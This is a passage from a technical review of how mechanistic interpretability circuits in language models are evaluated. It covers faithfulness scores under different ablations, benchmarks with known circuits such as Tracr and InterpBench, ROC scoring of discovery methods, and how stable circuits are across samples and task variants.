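The higher score with edges is harder to explain. Ablating components leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, while the edge-level test keeps only the connections specified in the circuit. The edge-level test therefore removes more of the model, yet it gave a higher score, so some of what it removes must work against the right answer. One candidate is the path from the name movers to the negative heads. Without it, the negative heads should suppress the right name less, as they do after the name movers are ablated. Miller and colleagues don't trace the cause, but they find the result concerning. The version with edges and specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and its median score was well above 100%.

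Restricting the circuit to specific positions removes more of the model, because it ablates the circuit's own heads everywhere else. For IOI this raised the score, so the heads' activity at the other positions must have lowered it on balance. Restricting positions gave low scores for the Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. Miller and colleagues conclude that the Docstring heads contribute significantly at positions the published circuit leaves out. We therefore can't correct for this choice by adjusting every score by a fixed amount.

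A faithfulness score also depends on the mix of test sentences. The IOI circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than on those that mention it second. A test set with more sentences of the first type would give the same circuit a higher score.

### Averaging before or after the ratio

Write C_i for the circuit's logit difference on prompt i and M_i for the full model's. The ratio of the means is a weighted average of the ratios for the separate prompts, in which each prompt counts in proportion to M_i:

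```
mean(C) / mean(M) = Σ w_i · (C_i / M_i),    with w_i = M_i / Σ M
```

The mean of the ratios gives every prompt the same weight, including those on which the model hardly prefers either name. Three invented prompts are enough to show the difference:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.17 | 124% |

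The ratio of the means is 3.17 / 3.5, or 90%, while the mean of the ratios is 124%. On the third prompt, the circuit's logit difference is only 0.5 away from the model's, a smaller error than on the first prompt, but the ratio is 200% because the denominator is small. If the model's logit difference on that prompt were 0.01, the ratio would be 10,000% and the mean of the ratios about 3,400%, while the ratio of the means would rise only to 95%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with ratios in the tens of thousands of percent.

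In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) confirm that small denominators cause most of the extreme scores. They measured how far the faithfulness score is from 1 on single prompts. On one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, this distance was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. Prompts with extreme scores usually had a full-model effect near zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts, so the circuits hadn't failed there. They recommend that an overall score penalise such prompts less, which can be done by averaging before taking the ratio. However, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others can then still score 100%.

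### The output measure and the baseline

Miller and colleagues kept the logit difference for IOI, but the same outputs can score very differently on other measures. If a circuit gives the right name a logit 0.1 higher than the wrong name's on every prompt, it chooses correctly between the two every time but recovers only 3% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. A circuit can also match the full model's logit difference exactly while giving some unrelated word the highest logit. KL divergence would reflect this because it compares the probabilities of all tokens. However, it can become infinite when rounding turns a very small probability into zero, which Wu and colleagues found in Pythia-160M.

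A high average faithfulness score is also weak evidence that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that the manual IOI circuit scores 0.956 under mean ablation but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. This circuit and three found automatically reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors, although all four preserved at least 97% of the correct choices. One reason may be that the model makes few errors on IOI, so they hardly affect the average. However, a Docstring circuit found with EAP-IG reproduced similar shares of the errors (69%) and the correct answers (66%).

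The score also depends on the baseline, the fully ablated model's result, which is counted as zero. Wang and colleagues calculated their result without a baseline. By that method, the circuit that scored 0.8 in the first section's example would score only 0.61. The baseline should come from the same kind of ablation as the circuit's score. A model fully ablated with zeros should have almost no preference between the names, so measuring it against the counterfactual baseline would give it a score of about 0.49, even though the circuit is empty. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* avoids this problem by computing a separate baseline for each kind of ablation.

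### Each ablation defines a different task

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct test to settle these differences, because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Under mean ablation over similar sentences, for example, an IOI circuit only has to choose the right name, while under zero ablation it must also contain the parts that establish that a name should come next.

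Whether an edge belongs in a circuit can depend on the ablation method. One example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. This edge doesn't belong in the circuit under resampling, which replaces its value with the identical value from another input, but it does under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information.

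The paper that introduced ACDC counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but the search methods it tested used or approximated resampling, so the methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues made all three methods work on edges and compared the results with the circuit that is correct under resampling. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

If one paper reports a faithfulness score of 87% and another reports 95%, we can't reliably tell which circuit is better unless we run both through the same test. Overlap with a published circuit also isn't a fair measure of a new method if the published circuit was found using a different ablation.

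But the argument doesn't justify choosing a test after seeing the results. With two options each for the unit, the positions, the replacement and the order of averaging, there are 16 possible tests, and a researcher who reports only the highest score has shown very little. The claim being tested determines some of these choices. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges to test a circuit made of edges, and ablating at specific positions if the circuit specifies them. The replacement should depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain.

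*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a similar reason for replacing activations with their means. A mean over the whole dataset also removes information that both prompts in a pair share but that differs between pairs, which a matched counterfactual would preserve. The circuit therefore has to include the parts that process this information.

### Practice in 2026

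Researchers haven't settled on one test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resample ablation and measures the KL divergence at the last position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses mean ablation, subtracts an empty-circuit baseline and averages before taking the ratio. Several papers now check whether their conclusions depend on the ablation method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports its main results with zero ablation and reaches the same conclusions with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions.

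*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses matched counterfactuals in all its comparisons but also reports results for some circuits under mean ablation. There, docstring circuits in Gemma-3 1B and Llama-3.2 3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2 1B had 0.92. The conclusion that these circuits are sufficient therefore holds for matched counterfactuals but not in general.

The replacement can also affect how well a method finds particular components. Gong and colleagues tried four replacements when looking for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. They measured the probability that a ranking places a backup head above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. When they ablated heads one at a time, this probability ranged from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means. Their own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. This one case suggests that a method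 that deals with self-repair may also be less sensitive to the replacement.

### CircuitKIT's six-part evaluation

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library that reports several results for each circuit instead of one score:

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness with counterfactual values outside the circuit |
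| Ablation | Faithfulness with zeros or means outside the circuit |
| Stability | Agreement between circuits found from different samples |
| Robustness | Whether the patching result survives paraphrases, distracting sentences and other counterfactuals |
| Baselines | Comparison with random circuits and circuits chosen by weight size |
| Generalization | Performance on a related task |

Seth and colleagues say that switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, and they credit this finding to Miller and colleagues. The experiments of Miller and colleagues show large shifts in the scores of fixed circuits, not reversals between methods. CircuitKIT's own results, however, do contain reversals. These are the scores for circuits in GPT-2 small on IOI:

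| Discovery method | Patching | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

CD-T, which tracks how much relevant information each component passes forward, ranks fourth under patching but first under zero ablation. EAP-GP falls from a tie for first to fifth. The reversal may be because CD-T's 15 highest-ranked components include 12 MLP layers and none of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified. Much of what MLP layers compute is probably the same for both prompts in a pair, such as the processing of shared tokens. Patching preserves this computation in every layer, but zero ablation removes it from layers outside the circuit.

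The results come from a single run, and the circuits at Seth and colleagues' setting keep about 70% of the components, so the exact ranks could change in another run or with smaller circuits. But a difference as large as EAP-GP's 1.00 against 0.22 shows that one kind of ablation can't replace the other.

The choice between patching and zero ablation also affects comparisons between models. With EAP-IG on IOI, the Gemma-2 2B circuit scored 1.00 under patching and 0.24 under zero ablation, while the Phi-2 circuit scored 0.98 and 1.00. The gap was larger for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.85 under patching and −2.61 under zero ablation. With the rest of the model set to zero, this circuit favoured complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favours complying with harmless ones. Seth and colleagues report negative scores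 as they are, because rounding them up to zero would hide such a result.

Which score is more useful depends on how the circuit will be used. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to choose which 30% of a Llama model to remove. Methods with better patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (correlation −0.78). When they instead stored less important parts at lower precision, the zero-ablation score predicted the remaining accuracy fairly well (0.73), but the patching score didn't. The pruning result covers one model and one task, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is a good guide to editing a model.

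### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied reversals on a larger scale. They compared pairs of equally large circuits for four tasks in pretrained models, including IOI and greater-than. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, was also the one that more often gave the model's answer on new prompts. (For greater-than, they counted correct answers instead.)

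Among circuits from four automated methods, the worse circuit scored higher in 18% of pairs with resampled values, 28% with means and 41% with zeros. With resampled values, the worse circuit also scored higher under other output measures, in 16% of pairs for the logit difference and 18% for the difference in probability.

These rates are less alarming for resampling than they look. With resampling, the circuits that the score wrongly ranked higher were on average only one or two percentage points worse. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts, so many of these pairs may be ties decided by chance. The comparison between replacements also favours resampling, because the test on new prompts always used resampled values. A high rate for zeros therefore shows that the two tests disagree, not that zero ablation is wrong.

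The disagreement can still be large. Geng and colleagues made pairs of circuits themselves by swapping parts of a published greater-than circuit. When the score used zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs it was worse by about 26 points on average. When the score used resampled values, the worse circuit scored higher in 4% of pairs.

They then took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the intact model's activations outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a selection that reversed the ranking on both sets. For 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 selections per pair, and a search this wide might also reverse correct rankings. Still, the result shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few activations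 outside both.

### What a report must state

For someone else to reproduce a faithfulness score, the report should give:

1. The model, the test prompts and their number, the share of each template, and whether the same prompts were used to find the circuit.
2. The full list of components or edges, their positions if the circuit specifies them, and how the test treats queries, keys, values and MLP layers.
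3. Whether the test ablates the circuit or everything outside it, and whether it starts from the original or the counterfactual prompt.
4. Whether it ablates components or edges, and at which positions.
5. The replacement value. For means, this includes the dataset, its size and whether the average is separate for each position and template. For resampled values, it includes how the prompts are paired and how many draws there are.
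6. The exact output measure, including which tokens count as right and wrong answers.
7. The baseline that counts as zero and the ablation that produced it.
8. Whether averaging comes before or after the ratio, and what happens to negative scores and denominators near zero.
9. The average output of the full model, the circuit and the baseline before any division, so that readers can convert the score to another definition.
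10. The score under at least one other replacement, even if it is much lower.

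## Testing methods on models with a known mechanism

Even if other researchers can reproduce a faithfulness score, it compares only outputs, and two different circuits can give the same output. Suppose an IOI circuit includes the backup heads but leaves out the name movers. It may still score well, because the backup heads take over when the test ablates the name movers.

Researchers build models with a known circuit so that they can count the correct edges a method finds, the correct edges it misses and the wrong edges it adds. Missing edges are especially hard to detect in other ways. Mueller and colleagues point out that ablating only part of the true circuit can reduce performance, so a drop in performance after ablating a circuit doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

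### Compiling a program with Tracr

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, illustrate this with the program from the previous section, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The compilation works roughly like this:

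1. Break the program into operations. This one marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position.
2. Assign each operation to a component. An MLP layer handles operations on single positions, and an attention head handles those that combine positions. Here, an MLP layer writes the marks and a head in the next layer averages them.
3. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each intermediate result, and set the weights so that every component reads and writes the right ones.

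For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

A compiled model's circuit follows directly from the program it was compiled from, but compiled models differ from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the compiled models' weights and activations are zero. Trained models are also thought to store many features in overlapping directions, which compiled models never do. A method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones.

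### Training a model to follow a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow given circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The last follows a simplified IOI circuit. The training goes as follows:

1. Compile a program with Tracr. The compiled model supplies the circuit and the right answers.
2. Set up an ordinary transformer with up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs. Match each head in the compiled model to a random head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth.
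3. Draw pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s, and train the new model on a weighted sum of three losses.
4. Stop when the new model passes every test on a separate validation set. Patching a matched component must give the same output as the same patch in the compiled model, and patching an unmatched component must leave the output unchanged.

The three losses are

```
intervention = Loss( compiled(b) with component V from s,  new(b) with the match of V from s )
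strictness   = Loss( right answer for b,  new(b) with an unmatched component from s )
behaviour    = Loss( right answer for b,  new(b) )
```

Using only the first and third losses, as an earlier method did, can leave part of the computation outside the circuit. Suppose the compiled model computes 3x + 2 in one component. The new model adds the outputs of three components. The matched one computes 3x + 2, and the other two compute x and −x. For b = 1 the output is correctly 5, and patching the matched component with its value for s = 4 correctly gives 14. But patching just the component that computes x, which isn't supposed to be in the circuit, changes the output from 5 to 8, and only the strictness loss penalizes this change.

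Gupta and colleagues confirmed the difference by patching every component. Many components outside the circuit affected the output after training without the strictness loss, but they had little or no effect after training with it. The weights of the InterpBench model they examined were also distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model.

The strictness loss still allows an unmatched component to contribute a constant, which only zero ablation removes. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their check with zeros, components outside the circuit did affect the output. The built-in circuit is therefore the right answer when ablating with resampled values or means, but not necessarily with zeros.

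### Scoring the recovered edges

A method that ranks edges gives a different circuit for every cut-off. For each cut-off, one can calculate the share of the true circuit's edges that the method has found and the share of all other edges that it has wrongly included. Plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In this invented example, three of eight edges belong to the circuit, and the method ranks them first, third and sixth:

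| Edges kept | Share of true edges found | Share of other edges included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The area under this curve is 0.73, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge (11 of the 15 possible pairs). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

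A high area under the ROC curve doesn't guarantee a good small circuit. If 10 of 1,000 edges are correct and a method ranks 50 incorrect edges above all of them but the rest below, the area is still about 0.95, yet a circuit made of the top 50 edges contains none of the correct ones.

The list of true edges is also less certain than the list of true components, because InterpBench's training patches whole components and doesn't force information to stay on the edges that the program specifies. Geng and colleagues noticed this when converting the benchmark's circuits for their experiments. Keeping only the listed edges could lose part of what the circuit's components contribute, so they kept every outgoing edge of those components, which raised the number of edges for one model from 30 to 587. Some edges that count as mistakes under the ROC measure may therefore carry information that the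 model uses.

### How the methods rank

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of their models. ACDC, which removes edges one after another, and EAP-IG did best. Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, came next. The original version of subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, did clearly worse than ACDC. Plain EAP performed poorly.

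Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference between them wasn't statistically significant, but with only 16 models, the test could easily miss a real difference. EAP's poor result may come partly from how the models were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors. EAP-IG may avoid this because its path can reach points where the gradient is larger.

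Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model on the IOI task for MIB, with six layers of four heads. The first version of their paper reports these areas under the ROC curve:

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.30 |
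| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Exact patching is last, with an area of 0.28, although it had one of the best results on IOI in GPT-2 small. Noise alone would bring the area close to 0.5, so there must be a systematic reason why the method tended to rank true edges below the others. The sign of the scores may be the cause, since ranking by signed score puts edges with a strong negative effect at the bottom even if they belong to the circuit. The cause may also be that exact patching tests each edge separately. ACDC also patches exactly, but it tests each edge with its earlier removals still in place, which is closer to how a circuit runs.

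These results come from a single model. The random ranking, averaged over three seeds, is 0.06 away from its expected value, so the differences among the methods that scored between 0.71 and 0.78 probably mean little.

In a third comparison, Geng and colleagues tested the circuits' behaviour instead of their edges. They ran four methods on ten InterpBench models and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. EAP-IG had the highest average on all ten models. EAP averaged above 95% on eight of them but only 59% and 26% on the other two. The most consistent result across the three comparisons is that some version of integrated gradients does well. Plain EAP and exact patching each do well in some tests and badly in others.

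### Comparing faithfulness with behaviour on new prompts

Geng and colleagues used the same agreement measure to check whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits. They call it Q:

```
Q(S) = average, over test prompts, of the share of answers
       on which circuit S agrees with the intact model
```

Everything outside the circuit has resampled values, with three draws per prompt. Faithfulness, F, is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit on a separate set of validation prompts. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the pair is misranked when

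```
Q(B) > Q(W)   but   F(W) > F(B)
```

A larger circuit could do better simply because it keeps more of the model. Geng and colleagues therefore compared only circuits of equal size:

1. They ran each method 30 times per task, with different random seeds and 100 prompts per run.
2. They cut every result to the size of a reference circuit for that task, such as 963 edges for IOI and 235 for greater-than.
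3. They removed duplicates and compared every pair of circuits from the same task and method. Thirty different circuits give 435 pairs.

The 18% of misranked pairs in the previous section was the total for all four methods with resampled values. The results for each method are below, with the average loss in Q among its misranked pairs, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Method | Four tasks in pretrained models | Ten InterpBench models |
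|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 7.2% (0.3) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 2.5% (0.1) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 8.4% (0.3) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 16.2% (0.1) |

The higher rates in the middle column are based on reference circuits that earlier researchers published for IOI, greater-than, Python docstrings and acronyms. These circuits serve only to set the size, and nobody has established that they are the models' true mechanisms. The docstring circuit, for example, gave the intact model's answer on only 34% of the test prompts.

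EAP-IG's 24.4% doesn't mean that its circuits are worse than EAP's. Its circuits averaged 99.7% on the greater-than test prompts, so a single changed answer could decide which of two circuits counted as better.

Ties also explain much of EAP-IG's low misranking rate on InterpBench, which was 2.5%. On seven of the ten models, its circuits had an average Q of 100%. Two circuits with the same Q can't be misranked, but the pair still counts towards the total. Of the 107 misranked pairs, 90 came from a single model. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness works better when the mechanism is known.

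### A better circuit may not be the true one

The InterpBench results also show a limit of Q. On nine of the ten models, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's answers slightly more often on average than the true circuit did, and on the tenth both reached 100%. On one of the nine, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% and the true circuit averaged 97.8%. Someone who chose circuits by Q would usually reject the mechanism the model was trained to follow.

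The EAP-IG circuits aren't necessarily wrong. They are as large as the expanded reference circuits and may contain all the essential edges, along with some that help a little. But Q can't show whether they do, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering the actual mechanism. Misranking shows only that two tests of behaviour give conflicting results, not that the true mechanism fails the faithfulness test.

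Another of their experiments comes closer to testing that. They removed between one and 75% of the edges from each true circuit, replaced them with the same number of other edges, and compared the altered circuits with the original. The ten InterpBench models gave 1,769 such comparisons:

| Values outside the circuit in the faithfulness test | Misranked | Misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
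|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 50 (2.8%) | 0 |
| Means | 84 (4.7%) | 1 |
| Zeros | 539 (30.5%) | 364 |

In this setting, faithfulness measured with resampled values is quite reliable. It ranked some slightly worse circuits too high, but never a much worse one. Faithfulness measured with zeros often ranked a badly damaged circuit above the true one. For one model, it got 72% of the comparisons wrong, with an average loss of 61 points.

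Both results partly reflect the experimental setup. Q again favours resampling, and so does training the models with resampled values. The gap between resampled values and zeros might be smaller in an ordinary model.

### What small models can't test

Failing on InterpBench's simple models doesn't always mean that a method will give unfaithful results on large ones, though Gupta and colleagues assume it does when they describe InterpBench as a worst-case test. EAP does poorly on InterpBench but matches the full model's behaviour well on most of MIB's natural tasks. The very small gradients in InterpBench models make them harder for EAP in a way that ordinary models may not be.

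Success on these models is also limited evidence, because each performs only one small algorithmic task. Khan and colleagues examined 84 of the circuits and found an average of 1.94 components in each, with a maximum of ten. Only 43 of the 163 components were attention heads. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small alone has 26 heads.

The training also discourages self-repair. If a model had a backup for one of its matched components, the backup would push the output back towards the original answer after a patch to that component. The compiled model has no backup, so the patch would have its full effect on the output, and the intervention loss would penalize the difference between the two models. The model that follows the simplified IOI circuit is a partial exception. Gupta and colleagues matched each step of that circuit to a whole layer, so heads within a layer could still back each other up,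 and the test would count all of them as part of the circuit.

None of these comparisons includes GIM or relevance patching. Gupta and colleagues ran theirs before either method was published, and Geng and colleagues tested only the four methods above. Edin and colleagues compared GIM's circuits with those of other methods only on natural models. Running GIM and relevance patching on InterpBench would be useful, for example to see whether halving the gradient at products moves true edges down the ranking. But we would learn little about GIM's softmax rule, which is meant to handle redundancy, because InterpBench's models mostly lack it.

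A more informative test of GIM would use a model trained to follow a circuit with a built-in backup head. The same training method could probably produce such a model, since the circuit can specify how the backup head should respond when the main head's output changes.

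## Checking whether a circuit is stable and better than chance

When there is no known mechanism to compare a circuit with, researchers can still run two weaker checks. They can find the circuit again from different prompts and see how much it changes, and they can compare it with random circuits of the same size.

### A circuit as an estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Each edge e has a score S on every pair of an original prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x̃. Researchers want the average over all the pairs that could represent the task, but they can only average over the n pairs in their dataset:

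```
target      μ_e = E[ S(e, x, x̃) ]
estimate    Ŝ_e = (1/n) · Σ_i S(e, x_i, x̃_i)
```

A selection rule, such as keeping the k highest estimates, then produces the circuit. A different sample gives slightly different averages, so it may give a different circuit.

To see how much of the variation comes from gradient error, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on every prompt pair, though only for IOI and greater-than. The standard deviation of an edge's score across pairs was often about half its mean with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with EAP. Better gradients can therefore remove only part of the variation, because an edge's true effect also differs from prompt to prompt.

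Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error of an average over 100 pairs is only 5% of the mean. The circuit can still change because many edges score close to the cut-off. Suppose two edges have true averages of 0.20 and 0.19, and their scores vary independently with standard deviations half as large. With 100 pairs, the weaker edge ranks above the stronger one in about 23% of samples. With 1,000 pairs, this falls to about 1%.

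### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues found circuits with EAP-IG and varied the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap samples from the original dataset, generating new datasets for the same task and paraphrasing the prompts.

To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number of edges in at least one. If two circuits of 100 edges share 80, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. These are the averages over all pairs of circuits:

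| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
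| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

They tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should have an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this minimum.

New datasets give more similar circuits than bootstrapping does, which is odd because bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. For IOI in Llama-3.2 1B, circuits from bootstrap samples also disagreed with the model more often, on 66% of prompts compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in something else, such as the number of prompts.

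Some of the Llama circuits were also very small. When Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings of the method on IOI in the instruction-tuned model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of only 5/7, or 0.71. Low overlap between such circuits may mean they are too small to contain the mechanism, rather than that the mechanism is unstable.

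The settings made a large difference on some tasks. For greater-than in the same model, taking the median of the scores instead of their sum and using counterfactual values instead of means gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit of the seven was only 0.09. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits from every setting had an overlap of at least 0.53 with the median circuit. In GPT-2 small, 330 greater-than circuits from many combinations of settings and samples together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. They all left out the other 98.6%, but only a few edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

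How much two circuits overlap also depends on which units are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from an ordinary transformer and one with 75% of its weights set to zero, both trained on short logic proofs. The overlap was high for the ten top-ranked attention heads but low for groups of connections, sometimes close to that of a random baseline. Even the overlap in heads fell sharply when they broke ties between equal scores at random instead of in a fixed order.

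None of these experiments covers GIM. Méloux and colleagues say GIM's noise may behave differently, but GIM still has to average scores over a sample and apply a cut-off. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another gradient method, designed to be stable. It ranks components by the gradient directions that paraphrases of a prompt share, and it computes the scores without counterfactual prompts. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP-type methods, but only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

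### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which the model receives a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". The letters stand for random words. Each of four conditions draws its words from a different frequency band, ranging from rarer to more common words, and a fifth condition mixes the bands. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

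The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits. The last column gives the approximate overlap of two random circuits of the same size, which is p / (2 − p) if each contains a fraction p of the edges.

| Model | Same band | Different bands | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
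| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically significant in every model. But repeating the search within a band changes the circuit almost as much as switching bands does, so a difference between single circuits from two bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

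To find out whether the extra edges have a special function, the researchers started from the edges common to all five conditions. They added the edges found for only one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

```
transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band
```

If the edges raise accuracy by 50 points on their own band and 45 on the others, the efficiency is 0.9. Measured efficiency ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Adding the same number of random edges gave only a 1–3% gain. The edges found for one band therefore help with copying in general, rather than just in that band.

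The edges common to all conditions recovered only 14 to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, whereas those shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. A better way to combine circuits from several runs is therefore to keep the edges that most runs select, rather than only those that every run selects.

The transfer wasn't perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. The main result is more convincing because the same tests correctly detected circuits with different functions in a positive control, which used six small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The evidence still comes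 mainly from one simple task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, and it doesn't rule out specialization at particular token positions.

The transfer tests kept only the edges in each circuit. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, enough to hide real differences between circuits. The choice of ACDC also matters to users of gradient methods, because EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in models above 160M parameters, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC.

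### Circuits that fail on another variant of the task

Changing prompt structure has larger effects than changing word frequency. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. IOI, for example, had versions with two and three people. In entity binding, the prompt contains a description of which object is in which box, followed by a question about one of the boxes.

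They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, using 600 prompts and keeping the top 5% of edges. For two variants i and j, they measured how much worse the circuit from i does on j than j's own circuit:

```
shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j on j) − f(C_i on j)
```

Here f is the faithfulness score on 200 test prompts. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise, which they estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts. The results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B together were:

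| Task | Both directions work | One works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

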